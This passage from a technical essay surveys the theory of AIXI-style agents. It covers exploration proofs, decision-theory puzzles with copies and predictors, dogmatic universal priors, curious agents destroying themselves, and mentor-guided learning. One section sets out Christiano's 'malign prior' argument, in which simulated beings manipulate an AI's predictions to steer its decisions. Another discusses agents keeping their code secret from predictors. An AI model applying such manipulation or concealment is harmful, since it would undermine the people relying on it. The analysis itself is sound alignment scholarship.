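The proof compares two shortfalls. The one-step shortfall $\delta_1$ is what the agent loses by not taking the best next action, given how it will really behave afterwards. The total shortfall $\delta_\infty$ is what it loses compared with the best possible policy. Kim and Lee show that

$$\delta_\infty(\text{now}) \le \delta_1(\text{now}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_\infty(\text{next step})\big].$$

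If the one-step shortfall never exceeds 0.005 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the total shortfall is at most 0.005 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.05.

But the "next step" in this inequality follows the action with the largest total shortfall, which the agent may never choose. The one-step shortfall therefore has to be small on detours as well as on the agent's usual path. Catt and colleagues needed the sensible off-policy condition to ensure this. Kim and Lee use exploration instead. Each of the $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions has a probability of at least $\tau/|\mathcal{A}|$ at every step, so no detour of limited length has a negligible probability. A predictor that becomes accurate along the agent's real history must therefore become accurate on such detours too. Longer detours hardly matter because of discounting.

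The same method works for Self-AIXI. Kim and Lee add random exploration at rate $\tau$, assume that the policy class contains the resulting agent, and prove that it too is eventually near-optimal. The sensible off-policy condition is no longer necessary. If the swimmer has two actions at every step and $\tau$ is 0.001, it jumps in by accident about once in 2,000 steps. Once in the water, it chooses to swim except when another random action intervenes, and a single crossing refutes every hypothesis on which it always sinks. It can then start to jump on purpose. (This assumes that it gets another chance, and that the accidental jump doesn't kill it.)

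The agent has to keep exploring at the same rate forever, so it never stops making deliberate mistakes. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, Kim and Lee's conditions allow one random choice in 1,000 steps. The agent must also predict returns over 66 steps to the nearest thousandth and insert a return into its history every 104 steps.

The theorem does not establish how long the agent needs to learn, even with these seemingly modest settings. With two available actions, the proof uses detours of up to 39 actions, whose probability is only guaranteed to be at least $0.0005^{39}$, or about $10^{-129}$. The proof therefore applies only once the predictor's error has fallen to a similarly tiny level. An agent might do well long before then, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. The theorem also doesn't provide an agent that anyone could run, because the known way to get a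 grain of truth for a rich class of environments requires a reflective oracle.

Meulemans and colleagues found another way to avoid needing the sensible off-policy condition. Their agents plan $k$ steps ahead, use self-prediction after that, and increase $k$ without limit as they get older. They approach the best response to their own beliefs without random exploration, although those beliefs may be wrong about actions they never try. An agent that plans two steps ahead would jump into the water, because it evaluates the jump together with the best move after it. For the same reason, it would return to the radioactive room, planning to enter and then make the correct move. Longer planning restores self-trust by bringing back AIXI's assumption that it controls its future actions.

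### Learning from someone else's clumsy episodes

AIQI's guarantee applies to histories that AIQI itself generates. Kim and Lee show that it can fail when the agent learns from another policy's actions. Their example is a game played in repeated episodes, with the reward given at the end of each one. In a version with five moves per episode, the reward is 1 for making the right move all five times, 0 for starting with the right move and then making any mistake, and 0.3 for starting with any other move.

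The policy that generated the training data is clumsy. After a correct first move, it makes each of the other four moves correctly with a probability of about 0.62, so it completes only 15% of these episodes without a mistake:

| First move | Rest of the episode | Share of episodes with that first move | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No mistakes | 15% | 1 |
| Right | At least one mistake | 85% | 0 |
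| Any other | Anything | 100% | 0.3 |

AIQI learns from this record that the right first move earns 0.15 on average and any other earns 0.3. When it takes over, it avoids the right move except when it explores, and earns little more than 0.3 in the next episode, while the policy that always makes the right move would have earned 1. More data from the same source would not help, because AIQI's predictions are already correct for the clumsy policy. AIQI's own experience might eventually correct its predictions, but the self-optimising property doesn't allow for that delay.

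AIXI does not have this problem here, because it models the reward for each sequence of moves and then plans its own moves. The record contains some perfect episodes, from which it can learn that five correct moves give a reward of 1. How often the previous player made all five doesn't affect its plan.

Self-AIXI also has a model of the game, but this alone doesn't protect it. If it mistakes the clumsy moves in the record for its own, $\zeta$ will predict equally clumsy play, and Self-AIXI will avoid the right first move for the same reason as AIQI. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI can be self-optimising, but they assume that the value it predicts for its own behaviour is already almost as high as that of policies known to succeed. The clumsy record violates this assumption, and they had not yet found any interesting classes of policies and environments that satisfy it.

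## Can such agents deal with copies of themselves and with readers of their code?

In ordinary environments, an agent affects what happens next only through its actions. A robot that turns left gets the same result whatever calculation made it turn. This changes if others can inspect the robot's program, predict it or run a copy of it, because two programs that take the same actions may then earn different rewards.

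### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A clear box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already studied the agent and put the million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

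Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An evidential agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 if it takes only the closed box, and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 if it takes both. A causal agent reasons that its choice cannot change what is in the closed box, so taking both always yields $1,000 more.

AIXI is closer to the causal agent, but what it does here depends on when it sees the money. In AIXI's environments, a percept can't depend on a later action. With a closed box, the agent sees the contents only after choosing, so "taking one box produces a million" is a possible environment, which a short program can compute. If the game repeats many times and AIXI has tried both options, it will probably settle on this hypothesis and take one box. It will then get the million despite being wrong about the causes. If both boxes are clear and the game happens only once, AIXI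 sees the million before choosing and takes both.

Wyeth suggests, with some hesitation, that a causal agent may take one box even in a single game. There is usually no way to find out what a program will do except to run it, so the predictor will probably simulate the agent, and the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. Let $s$ be the probability that it is. A simulated agent that takes one box causes the original to find a million, while a real agent that takes one box gives up $1,000. One box is therefore better if

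$$s \times 1{,}000{,}000 > (1-s) \times 1{,}000,$$

which holds whenever $s$ is greater than 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%.

This works for an agent that cares how much money the original gets. But AIXI maximises the reward in its own percepts, and a simulated AIXI that stops existing after its choice receives none of the million. No program can simulate AIXI exactly, so a computable predictor could simulate only an approximation. If the predictor analyses the agent's code without running it, the agent has no reason to think it might be a simulation.

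### A trade that depends on registers

Soares devised the precommitment game to test AIXItl, AIXI's computable version. In this game, the other player reads the agent's memory. The game takes place on a simulated grid where robots carry small computers whose registers hold their programs, inputs and outputs. A robot named Rob starts in the left of two cells with cargo worth $1. Another robot, Omega, waits in the right cell with cargo worth $100. After five steps, Rob's score is the total value of what the robots in the left cell are carrying.

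Omega will drop its cargo on the third step in return for Rob's, but only if Rob's first eight registers clearly show that Rob is about to drop its own cargo and then wait for a turn. Omega doesn't simulate Rob, and it would rather turn down an honest partner than trust a dishonest one. A short fixed program can earn the $100 by moving Rob right, setting up the registers, dropping the cheap cargo, picking up the valuable one and going home.

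AIXItl can never do this, however often the game repeats. It controls only what goes into Rob's output register. Its own program is stored in the other registers, and none of its actions can change it.

One obvious repair is to connect AIXItl's output to its program registers. Soares replies that the result stops being AIXItl after the first step, and that AIXItl's guarantees depend on it remaining AIXItl. The program that replaces it might not have a model of its environment.

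A reader of Soares's essay proposed a safer design, in which each action is a program that runs to its end and then reloads AIXItl from a backup. Omega's conditions cover only eight registers and one turn of waiting, so Rob could keep the backup in its other registers, make the trade and become AIXItl again. But AIXItl would still not understand that Rob runs AIXItl, and it would have no control over the backup. An Omega that also required the backup register to be empty would defeat this design.

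This design shows that the failure depends heavily on how engineers connect AIXItl to its body. Soares's main point is that the claim that AIXItl outperforms other agents with the same limits on time and program length assumes AIXItl is outside its environment, and this design doesn't refute that.

Wyeth considers such games very unrealistic, and compares them to a situation in which a doctor will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a particular pattern. People can't control individual neurons, but they can choose roughly what to think about. Wyeth proposed giving approximations of AIXI a similar ability, with an inner program that chooses and observes the thoughts of an outer one. In a later essay, Wyeth reported that he had tried to design an AIXI that advises a weaker reasoner but found little of interest to say, because an agent with AIXI's computing power doesn't need to manage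 its thinking.

### When thinking leaves a trace

Soares's Heating Up game penalises the agent for computing too much. In the version described earlier, a box of prizes destroys its contents if the agent gets too hot. Another version has two players, with these payoffs for Rob and Omega:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Rob exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

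Rob can exploit Omega only after a long computation, which heats Rob's processor. A cautious Omega measures the heat and defects whenever the processor has warmed up. The sensible response is to cooperate without much computation. AIXItl can't do this because it runs through an enormous number of programs at every step, so it gets 1 per round instead of 2.

Wyeth calls this somewhat unfair to an agent with no control over its own computations. Such an agent may learn to predict the heat, but none of its actions can reduce it. If an approximation can choose which computations to run, it can learn their effects just as it learns the effects of any other action.

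A reader suggested a different strategy, in which Rob computes hard in every round so that its temperature reveals nothing about its plans. If Rob exploits Omega in a fraction $x$ of the rounds, Omega earns $2(1-x)$ on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Omega does better by cooperating as long as $x$ is below one half. Rob earns $2+x$, which is more than it would get by staying cool. AIXItl runs hot anyway, so it might do well against an Omega that chooses its best response. It would do badly against the opponent Soares had in mind, an Omega irrevocably committed to punishing heat.

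### Choosing for every copy at once

Under Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, an agent should treat its choice as the output of a mathematical function. It should choose the output with the best overall result, taking into account every place where something computes that function. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor computed the same function to predict the choice, so the agent takes one box.

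Wei Dai's updateless decision theory has the agent choose and follow the complete policy that looks best before it observes anything. In an example based on Derek Parfit's work, a traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who reads people very well will give a lift only to someone who will pay $100 on reaching town. Once in town, the traveller is safe with or without paying. Causal and evidential agents that have updated on being safe see no reason to pay, so the driver foresees this and leaves them in the desert. An updateless agent pays, because "pay if rescued" was the better policy from the start.

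AIXI's shortest definition also chooses a complete policy before the first percept, but this doesn't make AIXI updateless in the relevant sense. The driver's decision depends on what the agent's policy would do in a certain situation, even if that situation never arises, whereas AIXI's environments respond only to the actions it has taken.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI with the wrong decision theory could be exploited. For example, an alien superintelligence might credibly threaten mutual destruction unless the AI paid it. Wyeth replies that an intelligent causal agent would see the danger and keep its code secret, or build a successor that nobody could exploit. Wyeth considers protecting the code a problem of security and cryptography that doesn't require a new decision theory.

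Keeping an agent's source code secret may not prevent these problems. A reader of Wyeth's essay objected that a trained neural network or a partial analysis could contain enough information about the agent to predict it. Building a successor has a limitation too, because a causal agent has a reason to change only for predictions that others have yet to make. If a predictor filled the boxes last year, a successor built today can't affect their contents, so the causal agent would design it to take both boxes.

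Wyeth also doubts that one theory could suit every case. Choosing an action, choosing a policy and designing an agent are different problems, and if the world rewards agents for how their code is written, the best code depends on the details of that world. This may be why Wyeth knows of no precise formulation of functional decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues say the missing part is a "logical counterfactual", an account of what would follow if a deterministic algorithm returned a different output. Updateless theory also has a computational problem. According to Wyeth, the leading proposals are claimed to beat every method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but their own running time grows exponentially.

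These criticisms show that the main rivals to causal theory are still closer to specifying what an agent should achieve than to defining such an agent, but they are not evidence that causal theory handles Parfit's driver or Newcomb's predictor well.

### Agents that belong to the universes they predict

Meulemans and colleagues try to get some of the benefits of functional decision theory without logical counterfactuals. Their agents hold beliefs about universes, and each universe assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. Joint AIXI does this too, but Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle, or a similar device they introduce, to let the hypothesis class include the agent itself.

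When the agent considers an action, it shifts weight towards the universes that make the action likely. If many of these universes contain a similar agent in a similar situation, the action is also evidence about what that agent will do, even if the first agent has never seen anyone else's code.

To measure how closely a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ are connected, Meulemans and colleagues compare the prior weight of the universe $\lambda$ that combines them with the product of their separate weights:

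$$S(\lambda) = \log_2 \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

Suppose the agent's policy takes 100 bits to describe, and so does an environment containing its twin. Describing both together might take only 110 bits, because the second description can reuse most of the first. If a description of $n$ bits gets weight $2^{-n}$, $S$ is 100 + 100 − 110 = 90 bits. An agent with separate beliefs about itself and its environment would give this universe $2^{-90}$ times the weight that an agent with joint beliefs would. The guaranteed limit on its total prediction loss would be 200 bits instead of 110.

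Meulemans and colleagues prove that a simplicity prior over universes contains cases where $S$ is arbitrarily large, whichever universal machine defines simplicity. On average over that prior, an agent that keeps the connections predicts at least as well as one that drops them, but it may predict worse in a particular universe where the agents are less alike than the prior implies.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

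In a Nash equilibrium, each player asks what would happen if they alone changed their strategy. This question makes less sense for copies, because if one program changes, the other may change too. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define two new equilibria.

Players are in an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium if two conditions hold for every player $i$:

1. The player's policy $\pi_i$ is a best response to their own beliefs $\rho_i$, when they judge each action by conditioning on it.
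2. Those beliefs are almost correct about how play will really go, so that $D_\infty(\rho_i,\ \mu_i^{\pi_i}) \le \varepsilon$.

Here $\mu_i^{\pi_i}$ is the true distribution over what player $i$ will do and see, and $D_\infty$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The beliefs must also have a grain of uncertainty, meaning that they give every finite history a positive probability, so that the player can condition on any action.

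The second concept, called simply an embedded equilibrium, replaces private beliefs with common knowledge. The players know one another's policies, and they share a distribution $q$ over the universes that nature or a designer allows. The real universe must be one of these. Player $i$ then predicts the result $e$ of taking action $a$ after history $h$ as follows, where $v_i$ is the real universe from that player's point of view:

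$$p_i(e \mid ha) = \begin{cases} v_i(e \mid ha) & \text{if } v_i(ha) > 0,\\ q(e \mid ha) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The players are in equilibrium if each policy is a best response to these predictions. The predicted consequences of an action are the real ones if the action can happen, and are otherwise given by $q$.

The main convergence theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which players know their own payoffs and see every move. It assumes that each player plays a best response of the kind just described and has beliefs with a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a time after which, with probability greater than $1-\varepsilon$, the players are in an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium for the rest of the game. If they also all start with the same mixture over universes, their play is within $\varepsilon$ of the play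 in an approximate embedded equilibrium.

The result is much less informative when players also have to learn their rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. As in the earlier game of matching pennies, players may never test a false belief. For example, a player may believe that if it changed its behaviour, this would be a sign that it lives in a universe with no rewards.

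### The twin prisoner's dilemma

An exact copy is the clearest case of a similar agent. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against its twin and receives these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the twin makes the same move, whichever move the agent makes. Cooperating is worth $3p$. Defecting is worth $p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$. The agent therefore cooperates if

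$$3p > 5 - 4p, \qquad \text{that is, if } p > 5/7 \approx 0.71.$$

At $p = 0.9$, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At $p = 0.5$, when the agent's move gives no information about the twin's, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 3.

The agents may not know at first that they are twins. Meulemans and colleagues describe a repeated game in which two identical agents care only about the current round. Each assigns some probability to facing an exact copy of itself, and otherwise assumes that the opponent's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each agent cooperates once it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

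Suppose the initial probability of a copy is 10%, so the odds are 1 to 9. The agents start by defecting. Their moves always match because they run the same deterministic program on the same information. If an independently drawn policy had a 50% chance of defecting in each round, every match would double the odds in favour of a copy. After four rounds the odds would be 16 to 9, and both agents would cooperate from the fifth round on.

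They might also defect forever. If 20% of the prior weight belongs to policies that always defect against a defector, repeated defection can raise the odds that the other agent is a copy no higher than 5 to 9, so the agents never start cooperating. The convergence theorem allows both outcomes, so the result depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a high initial probability of a copy, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of the same complexity.

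Wyeth also expects that learning from one's own actions will matter in games against copies, probably with a reflective oracle chosen to favour cooperation, but had not yet studied the question as of 2025.

### Rational cooperation or a mistake about causes?

A causal theorist would defect because defecting earns more whatever the twin does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defects. The players' moves match because they run the same program, but neither move affects the other. In the earlier parasite example, an evidential agent refused to pet a kitten because a fondness for cats was a sign of infection. The causal theorist would say that cooperating with a twin repeats that mistake.

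*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) sides with causal decision theory on the prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the dilemma differs from the standard Newcomb problem, and that the equivalent of taking both boxes is correct in the dilemma and in deciding whether to vote in a large election. The two players in its version meet only once, can't communicate and know little about how the other decides, so the argument is weaker for an agent that has proof that its opponent runs the same program.

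Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal theory treats a choice as an intervention from outside the world, which is wrong for an agent whose deliberation is one of the events in that world. An agent that ignores what its choice reveals about similar agents makes worse predictions and earns less reward, since two causal twins get 1 each where two evidential twins could get 3 each. A causal theorist can answer that the evidential twins are just lucky to face cooperators, and that anyone in their position would get 5 by defecting. But if both twins are deterministic and have the same information, the outcome worth 5 can't occur, because it requires one program to give two different outputs.

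Under functional decision theory, an agent cooperates with its twin because the twin computes the same function as the agent. It also pets the kitten, because the parasite doesn't compute that function. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues propose use evidential decision theory, so they can't draw this distinction in general. The reasoning that leads them to cooperate may also lead them to give up harmless pleasures, such as petting the kitten.

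These agents can cooperate without being wrong about causes. In the repeated games, every universe they consider has the players choosing independently once the history is given. The agent treats their moves as correlated only because it doesn't know which universe it is in. An AIXI-like agent can also cooperate, but through a causal error. Meulemans and colleagues give it the hypothesis that the environment copies its move, and it starts to cooperate under the same conditions as the embedded agent. They consider a high prior for this hypothesis hard to justify, although a program that returns its own input is very short, and AIXI's prior favors short programs.

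Twins that always cooperate never observe what would happen if one of them defected, so an embedded equilibrium takes the answer from $q$. Cooperation is an equilibrium if $q$ links the twins' moves closely enough, but not if the other twin would still cooperate under $q$, because defecting then yields a payoff of 5. The framework gives the exact consequences of each assumption but doesn't determine which one is right.

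The first assumption seems better for exact copies, because their moves can't differ. For agents that are only similar, the main danger is overestimating $p$. An agent that sets $p$ at 0.9 cooperates and expects a payoff of 2.7. If its opponent in fact chooses independently and cooperates half the time, the agent gets 1.5 on average, when it could have averaged 3 by defecting.

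## Does AIXI's optimality depend on an arbitrary prior?

Whether twins learn to cooperate depends on the beliefs they start with. AIXI's starting beliefs depend on its universal machine $U$, which acts as the programming language for describing worlds. A world that takes 50 bits to describe in one language might take 500 in another. The choice of language has little effect on prediction, but it can permanently change what an agent does.

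Any universal machine can run another machine's programs using a compiler. If the compiler is 1,000 bits long, switching machines lengthens each description by at most 1,000 bits, so a predictor's total loss over an endless sequence rises by at most 1,000 bits. Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error rises by roughly 350. In the long run, the predictor does equally well with either machine.

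This works because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so a false hypothesis loses weight each time it is wrong. An agent sees only the results of actions it takes, so a false hypothesis about an action it never takes can keep its weight forever. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI therefore has no guarantee like the predictor's.

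### The dogmatic prior

Their main construction works because a universal prior only has to give every environment in the class some positive weight. We can shrink all the weights in AIXI's mixture $\xi$ and give most of the freed weight to one environment of our choice, and the result is still a universal mixture.

Choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as always doing nothing. Let the favourite environment $\nu$ behave exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and give a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. The dogmatic mixture is

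$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both parts make the same predictions, so their odds stay at 1 to $\varepsilon$. Deviating yields no reward under $\nu$ and at most 1 per step under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If the value of $\pi$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, the agent keeps following it.

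For example, suppose doing nothing gives a reward of 0.1 per step. The agent assigns probability 0.95 to a harsh world, where any other action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and 0.05 to a generous one, where any other action leads to a reward of 1 forever.

| | Harsh world (0.95) | Generous world (0.05) | Expected reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deviate | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |

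The agent does nothing and receives 0.1. Both worlds give this reward for doing nothing, so its probabilities are still 0.95 and 0.05 after a million steps. If it lives in the generous world, it gets a tenth of the reward it could have had. Yet it still predicts very well. Its predictions about the course it takes all come true, and even on other courses its total prediction loss would exceed that of someone who knew the true world by at most $\log_2(1/0.05)$, or about 4.3 bits.

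The dogmatic prior keeps the agent following the policy only while the policy yields enough reward. If doing nothing yielded a reward of 0.04, the agent would deviate and discover in one step which world it was in. But even quite a bad policy can yield enough reward to keep the agent following it. Leike and Hutter describe an AIXI that receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and gets only every third bit right, when random guessing would get half of them right.

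If the agent's lifetime is finite, then for every policy there is a universal mixture under which only that policy is optimal, at least for the histories it produces. Leike and Hutter's indifference prior instead makes every policy optimal at once. For an agent with two actions and a lifetime of $m$ steps, they build a machine that reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask. If the third bit of the mask is 1, the machine swaps the agent's third action for the other one. All masks are equally likely, so both actions are equally likely to reach the environment, whichever one the agent chooses. Its choices therefore don't affect its expected reward, and AIXI's tie-breaking rule determines what it does.

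Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural. It has no programs shorter than $m$ bits, and the theorem no longer applies if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same. The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss, because it works for agents with unlimited lifetimes and its machine can run ordinary programs with a short compiler, only about 5 bits long for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05.

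### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by its weighted average reward across all environments. AIXI scores highest only if the weights come from its own prior. Suppose the measure instead gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where the reward is always 0 if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and always 1 otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter prove that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal prior. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

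Every policy is Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality doesn't set AIXI apart. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. Suppose policy $A$ does at least as well as policy $B$ in every environment and better in at least one. Then there must be some history after which the two first act differently. We can construct an environment that replays the percepts of that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent acts as $B$ would and 0 forever if it doesn't. $A$ does worse than $B$ there, which contradicts the assumption. The environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if $B$ is not.

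Given these results, AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of machine, and nobody has found a natural choice. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily other machines simulate them, but the stable weighting this requires does not exist. Another idea is to accept only machines with short compilers to and from a reference machine, but this still requires choosing the reference machine.

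Leike and Hutter prove that a universal prior can still make AIXI dogmatic. Their proofs use priors designed to make AIXI behave badly, so they do not show that an ordinary programming language would have this effect.

### Agents that explore until something destroys them

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. AIXI exploits what it knows as soon as that looks worthwhile, so it keeps the biases of its prior, which an agent that explores more can overcome. Lattimore's BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a slowly falling threshold. It is weakly asymptotically optimal whichever universal machine defines its prior, meaning that its shortfall from the best achievable value, averaged over time, tends to 0 in every environment of the class.

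Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall itself to tend to 0. Agents that never randomise cannot achieve this, but Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes a randomising agent called Inq that does. Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, which is true only of deterministic agents.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, assume that the real world offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. They show that any strongly asymptotically optimal agent then eventually causes every event that it keeps having a recognisable chance to cause, which may include its own destruction.

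Their proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it tries some routine, such as jumping off a roof, exactly seven times and then stops for good. Some computable environment is identical to the real one until the eighth jump, and gives a reward of 1 forever after it. The agent would have the same experiences there, so it would also stop after seven jumps and miss the reward. It would then not be optimal in the limit in that environment, which contradicts the assumption. So it must jump infinitely often if it keeps getting the chance. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is below 1%.

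The agent can escape destruction only if it runs out of opportunities to be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, and note that mental hospitals are wary of pens because a patient could use one for self-harm. They grant that the word does not fit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. But a robot acting in the world would have to lose most of its abilities to lose every such opportunity. They prove a slightly weaker version of the theorem for weakly optimal agents such as BayesExp. AIQI has the same problem because it takes random actions at a fixed rate forever, so any sequence of actions of limited length always has at least a fixed chance of occurring at random.

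Asymptotic optimality does not count destruction as a failure, because it compares an agent only with the best it can still do.

A more careful agent may never discover that a better action is available. In another of Cohen and colleagues' examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that this change never comes, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59, so some early exploration is worthwhile. But if it tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, its probability that the change never comes rises to 102/103. The expected value of trying again is then less than 0.46, so the agent takes the first action forever. If the change comes at step 200, the agent gets half the available reward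 from then on.

### Caution, mentors and good data

Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is too great. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

This seems a good defence of AIXI's planning rule. An agent with good grounds to assign a probability of 0.95 to the harsh world should do nothing. The problem with the dogmatic agent is that its 0.95 comes from a choice of language rather than from evidence, and planning more cautiously or boldly cannot correct that.

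Better data can overcome a bad prior. As in the earlier lever example, AIXI learns from actions that someone else chose, so if a person takes over the controls once, deviates and receives a reward of 1, AIXI will deviate from then on. Wyeth therefore treats bad priors as a reason to give an agent suitable experience before letting it act on its own, rather than as a defect in the theory.

But a record can refute only the dogmas that contradict it, and a prior could just as well favour a world in which deviations are safe until the lessons end and disastrous afterwards. Such a world takes more bits to describe in most languages, but a sufficiently odd language can give it a short description. The remedy therefore works well for an agent with mild biases but offers no guarantee against a prior designed with the lessons in mind.

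Cohen and colleagues turn supervised experience into an algorithm called Mentee. It normally maximises expected reward, as AIXI does, but sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions, with a probability that rises with how much it expects to learn from the mentor's next few steps. Its prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, measured as entropy, so it can't keep learning large amounts forever. The probability that it defers to the mentor therefore tends to 0, and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's, provided that it doesn't look further and further ahead as it ages.

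They tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time, and traps that gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward than its mentor and more than BayesExp, Inq and an agent using Thompson sampling. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

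The guarantee only compares Mentee with a mentor who may be far from optimal. If the mentor is safe, Mentee's exploration is safe too, but Mentee could still enter a trap while acting on a mistaken belief about where the reward is.

### Could other universes manipulate the prior?

Leike and Hutter's bad priors require a strange choice of machine, but Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior might be malign even with an ordinary machine. The prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so a very short program can get substantial weight even if it simulates an entire universe for billions of years. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains that intelligent beings may evolve in such a universe and gradually take control of it. The program also has to specify which part of the universe it prints, for example one cell of a grid at regular intervals.

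If the beings work out that someone elsewhere uses the universal prior to make important decisions, they may try to control what the program prints. They could first reproduce that person's data accurately to increase their program's weight, then print something false at a decisive moment. An agent relying on the prior might, for example, expect terrible consequences from every action except the one the beings favoured.

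Wyeth rejected this argument in January 2025. He called the predictor's universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria. Adversaria affects Predictoria's predictions only if its program reproduces everything Predictoria has observed, so the argument amounts to saying that Predictoria might be a simulation. Wyeth thought this added complexity without explaining anything. Different simulators would also interfere at different times and in different ways, and each day without interference would be evidence against them. If the evidence did favour a simulation, taking that possibility seriously would be good reasoning rather than a successful attack.

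Wei Dai replied by counting the bits each description needs. A program describing the real Predictoria must specify the laws of physics, the starting conditions, and a pointer to one planet, while a program describing a simulated Predictoria must specify the laws of physics, Adversaria's starting conditions, and a pointer to one simulation. The second program needs no extra bits for the simulating civilisation, which evolves from those starting conditions. The two descriptions may therefore be about equally long, and Adversaria could run a trillion simulations. It could also keep restarting them from the latest moment at which nobody had interfered, so that uneventful days would not reduce their combined weight.

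By April, Wyeth had partly changed his mind. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he explains that Solomonoff's prior doesn't assume that a computer is doing the predicting. Under the prior, the data could come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. A program for the real Predictoria therefore needs extra bits to pick out a sensor attached to a reasoner. Adversaria's simulators care only about reasoners who make decisions, so a program for Adversaria already contains much of this information. Suppose it takes 200 bits to pick out the right sensor in the real world, but only 190 to specify Adversaria and one of its relevant simulations. All else being equal, the simulation has about 1,000 times the weight.

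People know that anyone predicting their universe is part of it, so they have no reason to share this bias. The prior would then be open to manipulation because of the same dualism that causes the anvil problem.

Wyeth still doubts that the attack would succeed, and guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. For the attack to work, Adversaria must have simple laws, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, have enormous computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. Predictoria must also be able to work out what those beings want. Moments for interference that can be described simply also become rarer over time, so Predictoria should eventually learn that nobody interferes, although this could take many years.

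The beings also have to discover which part of their universe the program prints, and nothing they can observe depends on that. In a discussion of the essay *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one participant objected that the beings would have to understand the predictor well enough to control it, despite having less computing power than is needed to run it. Another replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ greatly in efficiency. Nobody has proved or refuted the argument. Wyeth now describes it as a needlessly complicated example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration.

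### Simplicity relative to what one already knows

A learner cannot avoid the problem by starting without any bias, because it needs some preference among hypotheses before it can learn from data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But of all the functions that fit the three observations, exactly one in 19 turns 0 into 0, and the same fraction gives each of the other answers. Past success with simple guesses doesn't help, since learning which guesses work is another problem of the same kind.

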